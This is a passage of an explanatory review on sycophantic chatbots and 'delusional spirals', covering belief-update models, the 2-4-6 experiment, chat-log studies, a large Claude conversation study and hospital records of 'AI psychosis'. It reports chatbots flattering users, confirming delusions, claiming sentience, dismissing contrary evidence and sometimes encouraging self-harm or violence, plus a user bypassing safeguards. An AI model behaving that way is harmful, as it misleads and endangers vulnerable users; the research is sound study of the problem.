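2. The bot privately draws two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing towards the falsehood.
3. The bot reports one fact. With probability $\pi$ it is sycophantic and reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion the user has just voiced, inventing a fact if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
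4. The user updates her belief as though the bot were always impartial.

The bot doesn't know the truth and isn't trying to convince the user of any particular claim. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral when the user becomes at least 99% confident in the falsehood within 100 rounds. Each report multiplies or divides her odds on the falsehood by 1.5, so she reaches 99% confidence once she has heard twelve more reports for it than against it.

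Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations for each level of sycophancy ($\pi$) from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial bot, but significantly more common at $\pi = 0.1$. At $\pi = 1$, half of the simulated users spiralled. A bot that is always sycophantic gives the user no information about the truth, so she ends up with whichever opinion she voiced first. As a rough guide to real assistants, they cite a 2025 estimate that puts sycophancy in leading models at 50–70%.

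They also simulated a bot that invented facts at random. It caused spirals too, but fewer than the sycophantic bot at every level above zero. Both bots give false information, but only the sycophantic one adapts it to the user, so some of the harm in the model comes from the feedback loop between user and bot.

### Why true statements are not enough

Chandra and colleagues also tested a bot that could choose which of its two facts to report but could not alter or invent any. Spirals became less common, but their rate still rose with sycophancy and was again significantly above the impartial bot's at $\pi = 0.1$.

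We can see why by calculating, from the paper's settings, how often each bot supports the opinion that the user has just voiced.

| | User voices the falsehood | User voices the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial bot | 40% | 60% |
| Always sycophantic, true facts only | 64% | 84% |
| Always sycophantic, free to invent | 100% | 100% |

The 64% is the chance that at least one of the two facts points the wrong way ($1 - 0.6^2$). The user thinks she is hearing facts picked at random, so she gives the extra support too much weight. The bot's true reports raise her confidence in the falsehood on average once it is above about 71%, and tend to lower it below that point. Three misleading reports in a row raise her confidence from 50% to 77%, and about 9% of users will hear that many in their first three rounds.

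Nadia's timeline was similarly selective. Her manager had presumably also done dozens of ordinary or friendly things that year, and a fair sample would have included some of them.

### Why a warning is not enough

Chandra and colleagues then gave the user a full description of the bot's strategy, but not how sycophantic it was. She started by treating every level of sycophancy as equally likely, then estimated the level and the truth together as she went along.

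This made spirals much rarer, but they were still significantly more common than with an impartial bot when $\pi$ was between 0.1 and 0.5. From 0.6 upwards the rate declined, because the user recognizes that a bot that agrees so often is sycophantic and learns to ignore it. A moderately sycophantic bot is harder to deal with, because the user correctly concludes that some of its reports are informative, pays attention to them, and is occasionally misled by bad luck.

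Combining the two remedies did not remove the effect either. An informed user talking to a bot limited to true facts was at increased risk when $\pi$ was 0.2 or higher, and was more likely to spiral than an informed user whose bot could make things up. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective use of facts is harder to detect than invention. The table is consistent with this, since agreeing 64% of the time is much closer to the impartial bot's 40% than agreeing every time.

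Yet a warning works very well for Nadia in the invented example. Suppose she now thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant always agrees, and a 50% chance that it is the honest adviser she originally took it for. The probability of five agreements is then

$$\text{if she is right: } \tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times \left(\tfrac23\right)^5 \approx 0.566$$

$$\text{if she is wrong: } \tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times \left(\tfrac13\right)^5 \approx 0.502$$

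Five agreements are almost as likely if she is wrong as if she is right, so her odds rise only from 0.111 to $0.111 \times 0.566 / 0.502 \approx 0.125$, which is a probability of about 11%. Her confidence peaks at just under 13% after the second agreement and then falls, because a long run of agreements makes her suspect that the assistant always agrees. By the fifth agreement she is 98% sure that it does.

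The warning works so well partly because Nadia considers only two kinds of assistant, and the bad kind is useless and easy to recognise. The user in the paper has to allow for every degree of sycophancy in between. If Nadia instead believed that the assistant agreed automatically in half of its replies and answered honestly in the rest, each agreement would still multiply her odds by 1.25. Five agreements in a row would raise her confidence to 25%, and 31 would raise it above 99%.

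She also starts at 10% instead of 50%, so her belief has further to rise. The 11% is her belief after one particular run of replies, whereas Chandra and colleagues counted how many of 10,000 users, including the unluckiest, ever crossed a threshold.

Real users don't always act on their suspicions. Chandra and colleagues mention Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who thought he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both came to suspect that their chatbots were being sycophantic but continued to spiral.

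Chandra and colleagues regard their ideal user as an upper limit on how well we can expect people to resist a sycophantic bot. That seems too strong a claim about real people. The simulated user can't consult friends or other sources or end the conversation, and she gives every report its full weight. A stubborn person who gives the bot's reports less weight might do better. The model does show that a spiral can happen without wishful thinking or faulty logic, but not how often spirals happen.

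### Two stable states

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, who work on dynamical systems, have a different model in which beliefs can switch abruptly. In *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026), a belief behaves like a ball rolling over a landscape. Let $H$ be the logarithm of the odds that the user gives to the false belief, so that zero means 50% and positive numbers mean leaning towards it. For a user with no initial leaning either way, the belief changes at the rate

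$$\frac{dH}{dt} = aH - 2r \sinh H$$

The first term pushes the user away from uncertainty with strength $a$, and the second pulls them back towards it with strength $r$. The strength $a$ is the product of an "echo gain", which is how strongly the assistant mirrors the user's belief, and a "flattery gain", which is how readily flattery sways the user.

If $a$ is less than $2r$, the user returns to 50%. Above that threshold, any small move away from 50% grows until the user settles on one side or the other. For example, if $r = 0.5$, the threshold is 1. The user returns to 50% when $a = 0.9$, settles at about 74% or 26% when $a = 1.2$, and settles at about 90% or 10% when $a = 2$.

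The abrupt switch happens when outside evidence against a settled belief becomes strong enough. With $a = 2$, strengthening the evidence at first lowers the false belief only gradually, from 90% to 79%. With slightly stronger evidence, the valley disappears and the belief drops to about 8%. If people are at all like this, a friend's mild objections may seem to achieve nothing until one more piece of evidence changes the person's mind.

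The evidence has to come from a source the assistant doesn't control. If the assistant picks true sources to suit the user's current belief, those sources act as extra feedback in the equations and make the belief harder to leave. This agrees with what Chandra and colleagues found for bots limited to true facts.

The two gains multiply, so the spiral depends on the tendencies of both the user and the assistant. When $r = 0.5$, an assistant with an echo gain of 1.5 would trap a user with a flattery gain of 0.8 but not one with a gain of 0.5. A joint harm should show this pattern, but Ghosh and colleagues chose to multiply the gains, so their model assumes an interaction and cannot be evidence for one. They did not measure either gain in real people.

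Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Teacher Knows It Best*, later added social contacts. They simulated a network of 1,000 people who each had an assistant and also influenced one another. Without intervention, the false belief persisted in the network. A few well-connected people who learned the truth and didn't conform to their neighbours could bring the average belief back towards the truth. The paper also describes a model by Gallacher that joins the fast loop to the slow one by letting the assistant's sycophancy change with the user's satisfaction. In that model, spirals develop faster, and sycophancy can emerge from the exchange itself.

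### Experiments with people

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested whether people become more confident when an assistant selects evidence to suit them. In a version of a well-known puzzle, 557 people saw the numbers 2-4-6 and guessed the rule behind them. They rated their confidence, received another sequence from a chatbot running on GPT-5.1, and guessed again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all three numbers were even. People tend to guess something narrower, such as "even numbers increasing by two", so a sequence like 8-10-12 seems to confirm their guess.

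The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its sequences.

| Chatbot's sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Without instructions on how to choose examples, GPT-5.1 had much the same effect as a chatbot told to confirm people's guesses. Participants became more confident, and very few found the rule. The confirming sequences all obeyed the true rule, so the experiment is close to a laboratory version of the bot that can report only true facts. In a fifth group, the chatbot was told to be enthusiastic and make people feel intelligent, and 11.8% found the rule. That is no worse than the result with the default chatbot, which hints that the choice of examples did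 more damage than praise did.

Batista and Griffiths also show mathematically why such evidence is circular. If the assistant draws its examples from the user's own hypothesis, each user becomes surer of it, but the average belief across many users gets no closer to the truth.

The experiment is good evidence for the user's part in the fast loop, because the researchers assigned people to chatbots at random and the differences were large. But a typical participant finished in about five minutes and had little personal stake in a rule about even numbers. People may hold on to beliefs about their own lives more firmly, or be even more pleased to have them confirmed.

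*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) examined how bias passes from people to an AI system and back, in experiments with 1,401 participants in total. In the first experiment, 50 people judged whether groups of 12 faces, shown for half a second, were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but the participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on these 5,000 judgements answered "more sad" 65% of the time.

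A new group of 50 people then did the same task, but after each answer they saw the network's answer and could change their own. Before working with the network, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. This rose to 50.7% in the first block of trials with the network and 61.4% in the last. These figures count only the answers they gave before seeing the network's answer for the same faces, so they had learned its bias and were not simply copying it.

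This did not happen when the answers came from other people. In that case, participants answered "more sad" 51.5% of the time, compared with 50.6% beforehand, which is not a significant difference. They changed their answers in 33% of disagreements with the network but only 11% of disagreements with a person. Much of this gap is due to how the answers were labeled, since participants changed their own in 32% of disagreements when the researchers presented human answers as an AI system's.

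The network exaggerated the original bias because people's judgements were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate answers with a bias of three percentage points added, it reproduced that bias. When they trained it on random answers with the same bias, it answered "more sad" every time. If there is no pattern to learn, the best strategy is always to give the slightly more common answer.

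In the second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. An algorithm that guessed about 25 points too high raised their average overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 percentage points. An accurate algorithm improved their estimates. Participants believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the two had influenced them equally when measured on a common scale.

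These experiments resemble the slow loop more than the fast one, because one group's judgements trained a system that then influenced another group. The network wasn't sycophantic, since it gave the same answer to everyone. The researchers also did not retrain it on the second group's more biased answers to see whether the bias would keep growing. For conversations like Nadia's, the most relevant findings are that people deferred more to answers labelled as coming from AI and underestimated the influence of a biased system.

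Neither set of experiments followed people through the whole fast loop in conversation. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) simulated it, with one copy of GPT-4o-mini playing a user and another playing a chatbot. The conversations open much like Nadia's, with a user whose team didn't invite them to lunch and who wonders whether this was deliberate. The researchers gave the users different levels of paranoia and the chatbots one of six personas, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Across 300 ten-turn conversations, a more paranoid message from either side predicted a more paranoid reply from the other (the coefficient was 0.45 from user to chatbot and 0.37 from chatbot to user).

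This simulation demonstrates influence in both directions, but the user and the chatbot were copies of the same model, and a third copy rated the paranoia. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users can reveal little about how people think. The result is better evidence about the chatbot, which became more paranoid in response to a paranoid user.

### What psychiatrists suspect

To explain AI psychosis, researchers in Britain and Germany proposed in a June 2026 review that three features of chatbots combine in what they call an "amplification spiral". Chatbots mirror the way a user speaks, produce highly personalised responses and avoid contradicting people (Dupré, 2026, *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis*).

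The mathematical models cover only the last of these. Mirroring and personalisation may help explain why users trust the assistant in the first place. People who share a way of speaking tend to feel closer, so an assistant that picks up a user's private vocabulary can seem like someone who understands them. If Nadia calls her manager's behaviour "the freeze-out" and the assistant does too, the phrase begins to sound like the name of a real thing. The psychiatrists contrast this with older delusions about technology, in which a person might have believed that a radio was sending them messages, but the radio didn't help them work out the details of the belief.

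This account is plausible but remains a hypothesis. According to Kashmir Life's *Beware, AI Chatbots Create ‘Amplification Spiral’ that Could Trigger ‘AI Psychosis’*, the psychiatrists stress this and add that no reported case has shown that talking to an AI system caused someone's delusions. Testing the hypothesis would require, among other things, varying the three features separately. An assistant that mirrors a user's language but readily disagrees with them might be harmless, or it might be more persuasive when it does agree.

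*Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, a clinical paper, considers it equally plausible that the influence runs the other way, with people who are already vulnerable being drawn to intensive chatbot use. Someone in the early stages of psychosis may be awake all night, avoiding their family and preoccupied with an idea that nobody else wants to discuss, and a chatbot is always available. Heavy use and delusions would then appear together even if the chatbot had no effect on the delusions. The paper suggests that such use may then worsen the underlying condition.

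## What do real conversations show about each side's part?

Chat logs record messages in order, so researchers can see who introduced a false idea, who elaborated on it and who kept bringing it up. The logs are weaker evidence of what each side caused, because researchers can't see how the same person would have fared with a different assistant.

### Nineteen people's logs

The most detailed logs come from people who already believed that a chatbot had harmed them. Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) collected these logs for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* through a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. The researchers discarded logs that were not in English, that they couldn't parse, or that showed no sign of delusions, which left 19 people, 4,761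 conversations and 391,562 messages. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, though the researchers couldn't identify the model for nine people.

The researchers kept only logs that contained a delusion. We can learn from them what such conversations are like, but not how common they are or which of the same behaviours also occur in harmless conversations. Two of the 19 people account for nearly half of the messages.

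The team, which included a psychiatrist, read the logs and drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do in a message, such as expressing romantic interest. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then scored every message on each code. When the researchers labelled 560 messages themselves as a check, the model agreed with the human majority 78% of the time, with 116 false alarms and 8 misses. Among the 280 of these messages that were picked at random, the model flagged 49 and the humans flagged 25. So the percentages that follow are probably too high, some by a lot.

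About 15% of users' messages showed delusional thinking. All 19 users treated the chatbot as a person and expressed friendship towards it, and 15 expressed romantic interest. The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21% of their messages, and attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5%. One chatbot told a user that the idea they had just described was the kind that becomes intellectual property worth billions.

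Moore and colleagues also count more than 70% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic. But one of their six codes for sycophancy, which applied to 36% of chatbot messages, is restating what the user has said to show understanding, as a good therapist does. The share of messages that flattered or agreed at the expense of the truth must be lower, though the code for grand significance alone suggests that it was still large.

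The researchers' summaries of the 19 cases show that the user's and the chatbot's roles varied widely. One user asked for mind-blowing insights about reality, and the chatbot came up with a "Stillness Wave Theory", which they then developed together. Another user came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future after the chatbot explained some physics incorrectly. A third asked the chatbot for a text that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted the text into new conversations and kept refining it. Eventually the chatbot told the user that they had built a kind of consciousness.

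In a fourth case, the user did as we would hope and showed the chatbot articles and accounts from people they knew that contradicted it. The chatbot dismissed them and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress. Nadia's assistant also set aside her friend's opinion, though much more gently.

### What tended to follow what

After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Romantic messages from either side also predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. Moore and colleagues note that romance may keep people talking, or that people already settled in for a very long conversation may be more likely to become romantic.

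Moore and colleagues read every message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, so these counts are more reliable. They confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 10%. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages. The chatbot discouraged violence in 17% of these cases and encouraged it in 33%. One of the 19 people died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

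It is wrong for an assistant to encourage someone who says they want to kill people, whoever the user is. These failures appear only when a user is in crisis, but they look less like Nadia's month than like the invented drug dose in the swap test, which was plainly a fault in the assistant. The logs contain both kinds of failure, often in the same conversation.

### Who kept the delusion going

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the same 19 people's logs to estimate how much each side influenced the other. A language model marked each message as endorsing a delusion or not. It marked 29% of chatbot messages and 15% of user messages as endorsing one. The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later messages more likely to endorse a delusion, an effect that fades with each turn. The effect can run from user to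 chatbot, from chatbot to user, or from either side to its own later messages.

| Influence | Initial strength (log-odds) | Turns until half is gone | Average multiplier on the odds of a delusional message |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.3 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 1.5 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 1.5 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 3.0 |

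The last column converts the paper's averages from log-odds and accounts for how often delusional messages occurred. A user's delusional message has a very strong effect on the chatbot at first, but after about two turns that effect is smaller than the chatbot's effect on the user. The chatbot's effect on itself is the largest overall. This makes sense because the software sends the model its own earlier replies each time, so if it has told someone that they discovered a new branch of mathematics, that statement stays in the text it is continuing.

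Many accounts of belief spirals, including most mathematical ones, focus on how the chatbot adapts to the user. If Mehta and colleagues are right, a chatbot that stopped deferring to its users could still sustain a delusion by staying consistent with what it had already written.

The researchers also tested the view that chatbots merely echo delusions that would have developed anyway. When they removed the chatbot's influence on the user from their statistical model, it fitted the logs significantly worse. This is evidence that the chatbot's messages help to predict what the user writes next, beyond what the user's own messages predict, but it doesn't prove that they cause it. For example, if a man stays up all night discussing a theory and grows more agitated, exhaustion could make his messages more delusional for hours, and the chatbot's along with them. Some of this would look like mutual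 influence. The labelling model was also given the three previous messages with each one it labelled, which could make neighbouring messages look more alike than they are. An experiment would show whether the chatbot's messages have a causal effect, but nobody could ethically try to induce delusions in people for weeks.

### How people describe it afterwards

Chat logs don't show what users were thinking or what was happening offline. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026), a group mostly at Stanford interviewed nine people who said they had been through such a spiral. Participants often began with practical tasks, such as coding or creative work, and drifted into emotional support, role-play or intensive collaboration on a large theory. Some came to treat the chatbot as an intellectual authority, and several thought it was sentient. Some acted on their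 beliefs, for example by contacting outsiders or pursuing patents. Participants described lost sleep, lost money and strained relationships.

The interviews are most useful for showing what users wanted. In the poster that Yang and colleagues presented, participants say they wanted discovery, visibility and validation, and one calls the experience a "shortcut to being remembered". Participants also describe rejecting the concerns of people around them, including family members. So users played an active part, since they brought hopes that the chatbot's praise happened to satisfy, and some resisted other people's attempts to interfere.

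People who have recovered from a delusion may remember it as more coherent than it was, and these nine came from an online community where members discuss such experiences. Moore and colleagues say that many of the people in the logs also gave interviews, and that the interviews match the logs. This agreement makes it less likely that participants invented or exaggerated events, but because many of the same people appear in both sources, combining them doesn't add many new cases.

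### 1.5 million Claude conversations

To learn about ordinary use, we need conversations that weren't selected because they went wrong. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. It used the text to rate disempowerment potential, which is the risk that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

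A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious intentions. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of the three kinds of potential in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a mild case of reality distortion, the assistant might not correct a mistaken statistic, while in a severe one it might confirm the user's belief that the government is plotting against them.

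| Kind of potential | What the ratings mainly concern | Moderate or severe | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant confirms doubtful beliefs or gives false information | 7,200 conversations (0.5%) | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user lets the assistant decide what is right or wrong | 7,883 (0.5%) | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over personal decisions or actions | 13,172 (0.9%) | 1 in 6,000 |

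The severe rates come from The Decoder. The counts of moderate or severe conversations cover those that Sharma and colleagues analysed in detail, so the true percentages may be somewhat higher. Action distortion is the most common kind when we include moderate cases but the rarest at the severe level. It seems that quite a few people ask Claude to make a significant personal decision or write a delicate message for them, but very few hand over decisions across their whole lives.

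Rates also varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5% for health and under 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

### What users asked for, and what they got

Sharma and colleagues had Claude summarise groups of similar conversations so that no one had to read individual users' messages. The summaries show that users took a very active part.

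When the assistant distorted reality, it usually validated what the user already believed and rarely invented something outright. In one group of severe cases, users described ordinary events, such as technical glitches or incidents at work, and asked questions like "am I crazy?" The assistant answered with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", and the users came back with larger theories about who was watching them. Most conversations with the potential to distort reality escalated, and users rarely tested their beliefs against anything else.

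Users seeking value judgements asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner loved them. The assistant called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave. Users also asked what to say in romantic messages, and the assistant wrote complete scripts, with emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before sending. They replied "perfect" and returned for the next one. These conversations tended to stay at the same level rather than escalate. Users seldom objected, but they did so more often to scripts and plans than to value judgements.

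These results don't establish that users bring most of this harm on themselves, because two of the three ratings depend mainly on what the user does. A conversation scores highly for value judgement distortion because the user keeps asking for verdicts, so we should expect nearly all users in those conversations to be asking for them. The finding about reality distortion is more informative because that rating depends on what the assistant does. Users in those conversations could have been indifferent to the assistant's false claims or argued with them, but most sought confirmation and built on it.

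Asking for confirmation is also ambiguous. Someone who writes "am I crazy?" may want to hear "no", but they may also be checking a worrying idea with someone else, as a sensible person would. Nadia's first question, whether it was strange that she hadn't been invited, was this kind of question. An assistant that answers candidly could end a spiral when the user has invited it to.

### Which users were most at risk

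The researchers also rated four "amplifying factors": whether the user treated the assistant as an authority, was emotionally attached to it, relied on it to function, or was vulnerable, for example because of bereavement or a mental health crisis. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. Disempowerment potential was generally more common when each factor was more severe. Among conversations with that potential, signs of actual disempowerment also became more common as each factor became more severe, most of all with authority and attachment.

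We would expect this pattern if the harm depended partly on the user, but it does not yet establish an interaction effect. Everyone in the study was using Claude, so the study fills in at most one column of the invented table of ordinary and susceptible users with candid and sycophantic assistants. Also, one model rated both the user's vulnerability and the assistant's behaviour from the same text, so a conversation that seemed alarming overall may have received high ratings for both.

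Sharma and colleagues expect rates to vary substantially between providers because their assistants behave differently and attract different people. Two of the study's four authors worked at Anthropic, which has a stake in the results, though the findings are not flattering to the company. Anthropic acknowledges that analyses by AI labs often answer the lab's questions rather than those of outside researchers, and it has piloted a programme in which three outside institutions designed their own studies of Claude data.

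### Why potential is not measured harm

The Decoder repeats an example in which someone having relationship difficulties asks Claude whether their partner is manipulative. If Claude simply agrees, it may distort the person's view of reality. If it tells them to put self-protection before communication, it may displace their values. If it drafts a confrontational message and they send it, they may be acting in a way they otherwise wouldn't.

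Each step is uncertain. The partner could really be manipulative, the person could already value self-protection above all, and the message could be close to what they would have written anyway. The rater sees only the transcript, which gives one side of the relationship. This is a serious limitation because reality distortion most often concerned what other people were thinking or feeling. A rater reading Nadia's conversations would see a list of five true incidents but couldn't find out why her manager had left her off the invitation.

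Sharma and colleagues therefore looked separately for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%. In the reality distortion cases, users ended relationships, sent confrontational messages and prepared public announcements, and most still held the false belief when the conversation ended. In the action distortion cases, users sent messages the assistant had drafted and later regretted them, saying things like "it wasn't me".

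The researchers regard these figures as likely lower bounds, since people who come to regret something may never return to tell the assistant. Nadia would not have been counted among those with regrets. However, the rates are so low that if the rater wrongly found signs of harm in one conversation in 2,000, those errors would account for all of the apparent reality distortion. In the published check, over 95% of ratings fell within one level of a human's on the four-level scale, but that check is too coarse to rule out such errors.

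### Ratings from users, and the trend over 2025

Anthropic keeps conversations that users have rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down for longer than others, so the researchers could use them to look further back. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any kind of harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did conversations in which users had apparently adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average only where the signs of harm concerned value judgements or actions, and so often included regret.

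This supports the first half of the slow loop, in which users approve of replies that may be bad for them. The second half, in which training turns that approval into behaviour, looked weaker. The researchers had Claude write 3,600 sample conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw disempowering replies. They then generated several replies to each and selected the ones that scored best on a model of human preferences like those developers use in training. Selecting harder for high scores barely changed how often the replies were disempowering, so this kind of training may neither worsen the problem much nor fix it.

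In a sample of over 500,000 rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 had come out shortly before June, but new models alone probably don't explain the rise, because it took several months and their effect should have appeared more suddenly. A shift toward more personal topics doesn't fully explain it either, because rates also rose within the riskiest topics.

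Signs of user vulnerability rose too, perhaps because people had become more willing to confide in Claude. Fewer people may also have clicked thumbs-down over broken code as the models improved, which would have made personal conversations a larger share of those with ratings. The available data aren't enough to separate these explanations, so the trend may reflect a change in the assistant, its users, or only in who leaves ratings.

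### One hospital's patients

Clinical records have the advantage that a professional has examined the person. Zachary Bergson and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee reported in *JAMA Psychiatry* on 7 October 2026 that 61% of "AI psychosis" cases involved a first episode. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), the researchers classified 28 of the 215,712 patients who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026 as having AI psychosis, or about one in 7,700.

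According to an earlier version of the paper, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, the researchers searched the records for words such as "ChatGPT" and kept patients whose primary diagnosis included psychosis. Three raters then read the notes and sorted 73 patients into three groups. The percentage for the last group comes from *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article about the study.

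| Group | Patients | In their first episode |
|---|---|---|
| AI psychosis | 28 | 61% |
| Delusions about AI, but no evidence of using a chatbot | 28 | 29% |
| Neutral chatbot use | 17 | 18% |

The 61% is the share of AI psychosis patients who were in a first episode, not the risk that someone in a first episode will develop AI psychosis. Calculating that risk would require knowing how many first-episode patients there were and how many of them used chatbots. The other two groups suggest that first episodes weren't equally common among all patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI, but the 18% is only three of 17 people. Doctors may also ask more about a patient's recent life when the patient has never been ill before, which would make them more likely to record that a chatbot was involved.

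The raters also classified the chatbot's part in the delusion using four roles: catalyst, amplifier, co-author and object. Harvard Gazette (2026) describes a scheme with the same roles by the psychiatrist John Torous and two co-authors. At Vanderbilt, the chatbot was most often an amplifier that worsened existing symptoms (64% of cases), and in 21% it was the object of the delusion. Lee counts only three patients for whom it was a catalyst. If the raters were right, most of these patients already had symptoms that the chatbot made worse, which fits the pattern of joint harm. But the raters worked from notes that clinicians had written for other purposes, and they used a scale that nobody has clinically validated.

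Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers note that this model was known for sycophancy. The timing could mean that the assistant's behaviour made a difference, but it could also reflect more people using chatbots each year and clinicians starting to read and ask about AI psychosis.

Case reports describe some apparent exceptions to the pattern of users already having symptoms. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He began using ChatGPT heavily for his master's thesis and moved on to personal matters. Over eight weeks he became convinced that he belonged to an international resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these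 beliefs. Seven months after leaving hospital, he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

Østergaard thinks the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. It shows that someone with no known history can develop such delusions. However, mania often first appears in early adulthood, and we can't tell from a single case how much of the chatbot use was a cause and how much was a symptom.

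### How common is it?

The available estimates count different things.

| What researchers counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Severe reality distortion potential | Claude conversations | 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs of actual reality distortion | Claude conversations | 1 in 2,100 |
| Possible harm from chatbot use | Danish psychiatric patients | about 1 in 1,400 |
| AI psychosis | Vanderbilt mental health patients | about 1 in 7,700 |

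The Danish figure comes from two sources. PsyPost reports that researchers searched the notes of nearly 54,000 patients in the Central Denmark Region for mentions of chatbots, and Moore and colleagues report that 38 may have been harmed. That count covers harm to mental health in general, which is probably one reason the rate is higher than at Vanderbilt. Both hospital figures probably miss cases, because a patient counts only if chatbots came up and a clinician wrote it down. Neither figure applies to the general public, because most people who use an assistant are not psychiatric patients, and people like Nadia never see a psychiatrist about it.

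We can't convert a rate per conversation into a rate per person unless we know how the bad conversations are distributed among users. Suppose everyone has 300 conversations a year. If severe reality distortion potential occurred at random in one conversation out of 1,300, about 21% of users would encounter it at least once a year. If it were concentrated in people who each had 30 such conversations, fewer than 1% would. The Stanford logs, in which some people exchanged tens of thousands of messages, make concentration more plausible, but the Claude study can't distinguish between the two patterns because it treated each conversation separately.

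### The same person with a different assistant

One patient's case comes close to the comparison that all of these sources lack. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who developed delusions while using a chatbot. She recovered and left hospital, but according to MedPage Today (2025), she was readmitted months later with new delusions, which had again developed while she was using ChatGPT. By then she was using an upgraded version, which she found "much harder to manipulate".

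The second version didn't protect her enough, if at all, so the first version's agreeableness may not have been essential. But someone who has recently had an episode of psychosis is at greater risk of another whatever software they use, so the two occasions weren't a fair test of the two versions. Her choice of words still suggests that she noticed the resistance and tried to get past it.

Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, plan to work with Stanford researchers on a study that compares patients' chat logs with their histories and treatment records (UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*). The comparison could show whether symptoms began before or after the heavy use. The study would still follow each patient with whichever assistant they chose.

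## Does using an assistant make people dependent on it?

Several studies find that people who use chatbots heavily are lonelier on average than people who use them less. Loneliness may lead people to use chatbots, chatbots may make people lonelier, or both. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations with a single survey, because heavy users would be lonelier in every case.

Following the same people over time helps a little in separating cause from effect. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, studied more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When they measured loneliness with one question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots tended to become lonelier. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots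 more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict later connection. In *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, published by the Association for Psychological Science, Dunn interprets this as evidence that lonely people turn to AI, which may then make them lonelier. That could well be right, but it is worrying that the direction of the effect changes with the questionnaire. Something else, such as a divorce, might also make a person both chat more and feel lonelier.

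Loneliness also differs from dependence. Most studies measure only part of dependence, such as whether people miss the chatbot, intend to use it again or see less of their friends.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

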